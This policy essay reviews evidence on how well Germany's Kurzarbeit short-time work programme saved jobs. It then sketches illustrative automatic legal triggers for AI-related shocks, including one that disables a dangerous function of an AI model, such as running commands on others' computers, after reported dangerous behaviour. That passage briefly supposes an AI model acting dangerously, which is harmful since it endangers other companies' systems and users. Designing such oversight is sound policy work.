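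Use of Kurzarbeit, Germany's short-time work programme, peaked in spring 2009 at just under 1.5 million people, or 5.5% of insured employees, according to the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2020). In 2009 Germany was the only G7 country where employment did not fall, although its GDP shrank by almost 6%. The IMF's *Kurzarbeit* (2020) attributes about a third of the cut in working time per employee to the programme. Much of the rest came from workers drawing on overtime accounts and saved leave.

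The pandemic was a much larger test. The Bundestag dates the first special law to 13 March 2020 and an ordinance to 25 March. The government let firms qualify with only 10% of their workers affected, paid employers' social security contributions on the lost hours, and later raised the replacement rate for people who had been on the programme for more than three months. It expected up to 2.35 million recipients, and the Federal Employment Agency had €26 billion in reserve, according to DW's *Short-time work a vital tool in Germany*. Nearly 6 million people received payments in April, and the programme cost about €22.1 billion that year.

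Germany passed its law only two weeks before Congress passed the CARES Act. Germany benefited more from already having a programme that employers and officials knew how to use. Hertweck, in *Extension of short-time work schemes during the Great Recession*, similarly found that countries with an existing scheme had an advantage, though the scheme's effect on unemployment weakened as more people joined.

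### How many jobs did it save?

Researchers disagree about whether the government's decisions added much to the standing rules. VoxEU's *Short-time work* presents a model in which the ordinary rules saved 466,000 German jobs in the Great Recession. It finds that loosening those rules had no significant effect on unemployment. Firms on the verge of layoffs already used the programme, so easier access mainly attracted firms that would have kept their workers anyway.

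Gehrke and Hochmuth (2018), in *Counteracting Unemployment in Crises*, reached a different conclusion by estimating the effects separately for good and bad times. They estimate that loosening the rules saves up to 0.8 jobs per additional participant in a deep crisis and 0.5 in a normal recession. In an expansion, it saves none at first and may later reduce employment because it ties workers to shrinking firms. But they estimate that the discretionary part lowered German unemployment by only 0.2 percentage points in the Great Recession.

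Estimates for the pandemic are further apart. Aiyar and Dao (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Job-Retention Schemes*, compared German states where different shares of workers were eligible. They estimate that without the expansion, unemployment in the second quarter of 2020 would have been 2.9 percentage points higher than the actual 6.2%, which is well over a million more people out of work. IamExpat's *Study* reports an estimate of 2.2 million jobs saved, based on the hours that participants did not work. Kagerl (2024), in *The Employment and Windfall Effects of Short-Time Work*, compared similar firms inside and outside the programme and estimated that it saved up to 500,000 jobs in 2020.

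The programme supported 8.75 million jobs at some point that year, or 17.5 for each job Kagerl estimates it saved. The ratio exaggerates the waste, since many people lost only some of their hours for a few months. Kagerl's calculation also leaves out jobs elsewhere that survived because participants kept spending. But some firms took the money while reporting in surveys that the pandemic had not hurt them.

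Some evidence supports critics' claim that the programme props up failing firms. During the pandemic, less productive firms were more likely to use it, although Kagerl found no such pattern in the financial crisis. The gain in employment also vanished soon after firms left the programme. Aiyar and Dao compared several countries after 2009 and found that heavy use was associated with a worse allocation of workers only where it was already poor.

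Lengthening the programme seems to help less than having it. In December 2012 the government unexpectedly raised the limit from six months to 12, including for some firms already taking part. Brinkmann and colleagues compared firms that joined just before and just after the cutoff. A year after joining, firms with the longer limit had not kept significantly more of their workers. Wages at those firms had grown up to 5.9 percentage points faster, because firms with the shorter limit held down pay instead of laying people off.

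Temporary extensions are also easy to repeat. The government raised the limit to 24 months for 2025. The Federal Employment Agency's research institute, IAB (2024), criticized the plan and recommended training and long-term investment instead. A year later the government kept the 24-month limit until 31 December 2026 at the latest, under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025). Even the employers' federation, BDA (2025), whose members benefit from the subsidy, objected that it prolongs stagnation when a firm's problems are structural.

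That criticism matters for AI. If a company puts its translators on half hours because an AI system does the rest of their work, the missing hours probably won't return after 24 months. The programme could give the translators time to retrain, but it would be paying to preserve jobs the company no longer needed.

Research on both sides suggests that a severe recession would be a better trigger for loosening the rules. VoxEU recommends deciding in advance to extend payments in severe recessions, so that firms can plan on it. Gehrke and Hochmuth's results support tying that change to a deep fall in output, not an ordinary slowdown.

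### An illustration for each AI shock

The following designs are illustrations, and their thresholds are round numbers that nobody has tested. Each would need a new law.

| | Job losses | Cyber incident | Model failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The Sahm rule fires, or the share of people aged 25–54 with a job falls one point below its three-year high | A major payment processor handles less than half its usual volume for three days | Two unconnected customers, or one government evaluator, report the same dangerous behaviour with records |
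| Who confirms it | The Labor Department, which only checks the arithmetic | A CISA duty officer, before the three days are over | The AI regulator's duty officer, within six hours of the start |
| What starts | 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefits | Treasury loans to businesses that the processor can't pay | The developer switches off the dangerous function |
| When it lapses | Six months after both signals stop, or after two years unless Congress renews it | When volume returns to 80%, or after 30 days | After 24 hours, or seven days if the officer confirms it |
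| Who can stop it | Congress, by passing a law | CISA's director | The regulator, or a judge if the developer appeals |

The jobs design has a second signal because the unemployment rate misses displaced workers who stop looking for work. The two-year limit makes Congress consider whether the job losses are lasting and people need a different kind of help.

In the cyber design, the officer has to establish only that the outage is real, not who caused it. The check happens during the three days, so it adds no delay. If the officer says nothing, the loans start. Longer technical help could come from the 120-day declaration that the Secretary of Homeland Security can already make.

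The model design limits the automatic step to one function of an AI model, such as the ability to run commands on other companies' computers. Harsher steps need more approval, as on Ackerman's escalator. Only the head of the regulator could halt the whole AI model, for up to 72 hours. After that, a judge would have to approve each further week, and the evidence would have to be stronger each time.

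### Gaming, deadlock and delay

No single employer can move national unemployment enough to start the extra benefits. But a government could pressure the statisticians, or a later Congress could change a definition. The other two signals are easier to manipulate. A processor might overstate its volume to hide its trouble, so CISA would need to check the figures against banks' records. A clinic would gain little by exaggerating its losses if it had to repay the loan.

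A company could try to disable a competitor's model by filing false reports. The law could require named customers and complete records, and penalize fraud, but a regulator can't verify much in the first hour. Suppose false reports caused 20 six-hour interruptions a year. If restricting one function costs users $1 million an hour and halting the whole model costs them $20 million an hour, the restrictions would cost $120 million a year and the halts would cost $2.4 billion. This is a good reason to make only the restriction automatic.

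Officials may abuse the process too. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2020) warns that presidents are increasingly tempted to invent crises to gain extraordinary powers. The model design makes such abuse harder because someone other than the regulator that confirms the signal has to send it. But a regulator that wants a company restricted could still encourage a customer or an evaluator to send a signal.

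Deadlock is the biggest weakness of the jobs design. If Congress couldn't agree after two years, the extra weeks would end even if unemployment was still 9%. The law could at least let people already collecting them finish their 13 weeks. Removing the two-year limit would also protect people who hadn't started collecting, but benefits designed for a temporary slump might then continue for a decade. Legislators could try to make a lapse painful for both parties, but Congress tried that in 2011 with automatic budget cuts, and the cuts took effect anyway.

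Deadlock is less of a risk for loans because most outages should be over within 30 days. The model design avoids deadlock by having a judge decide on extensions, since a judge doesn't need a majority to act. But the judge would depend on technical evidence that the developer largely controls.

When an official must confirm a signal before the response begins, the main danger is delay. Presidents now take an average of six weeks to approve disaster aid, but the damage from a failing AI model could multiply within hours. In the model design, the automatic response therefore comes first and the officer reviews it afterwards.

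A deadline for confirmation helps only if the law also specifies what happens when nobody confirms in time. If the AI regulator's duty officer doesn't answer, the restriction stays in place for the rest of the 24 hours, because a day without one function usually does less harm than an uncontrolled failure. A full halt never starts just because an official failed to answer. Both agencies would need someone with the authority to decide on duty at all hours, and unannounced drills would test whether that person could reach the developer in the middle of the night.
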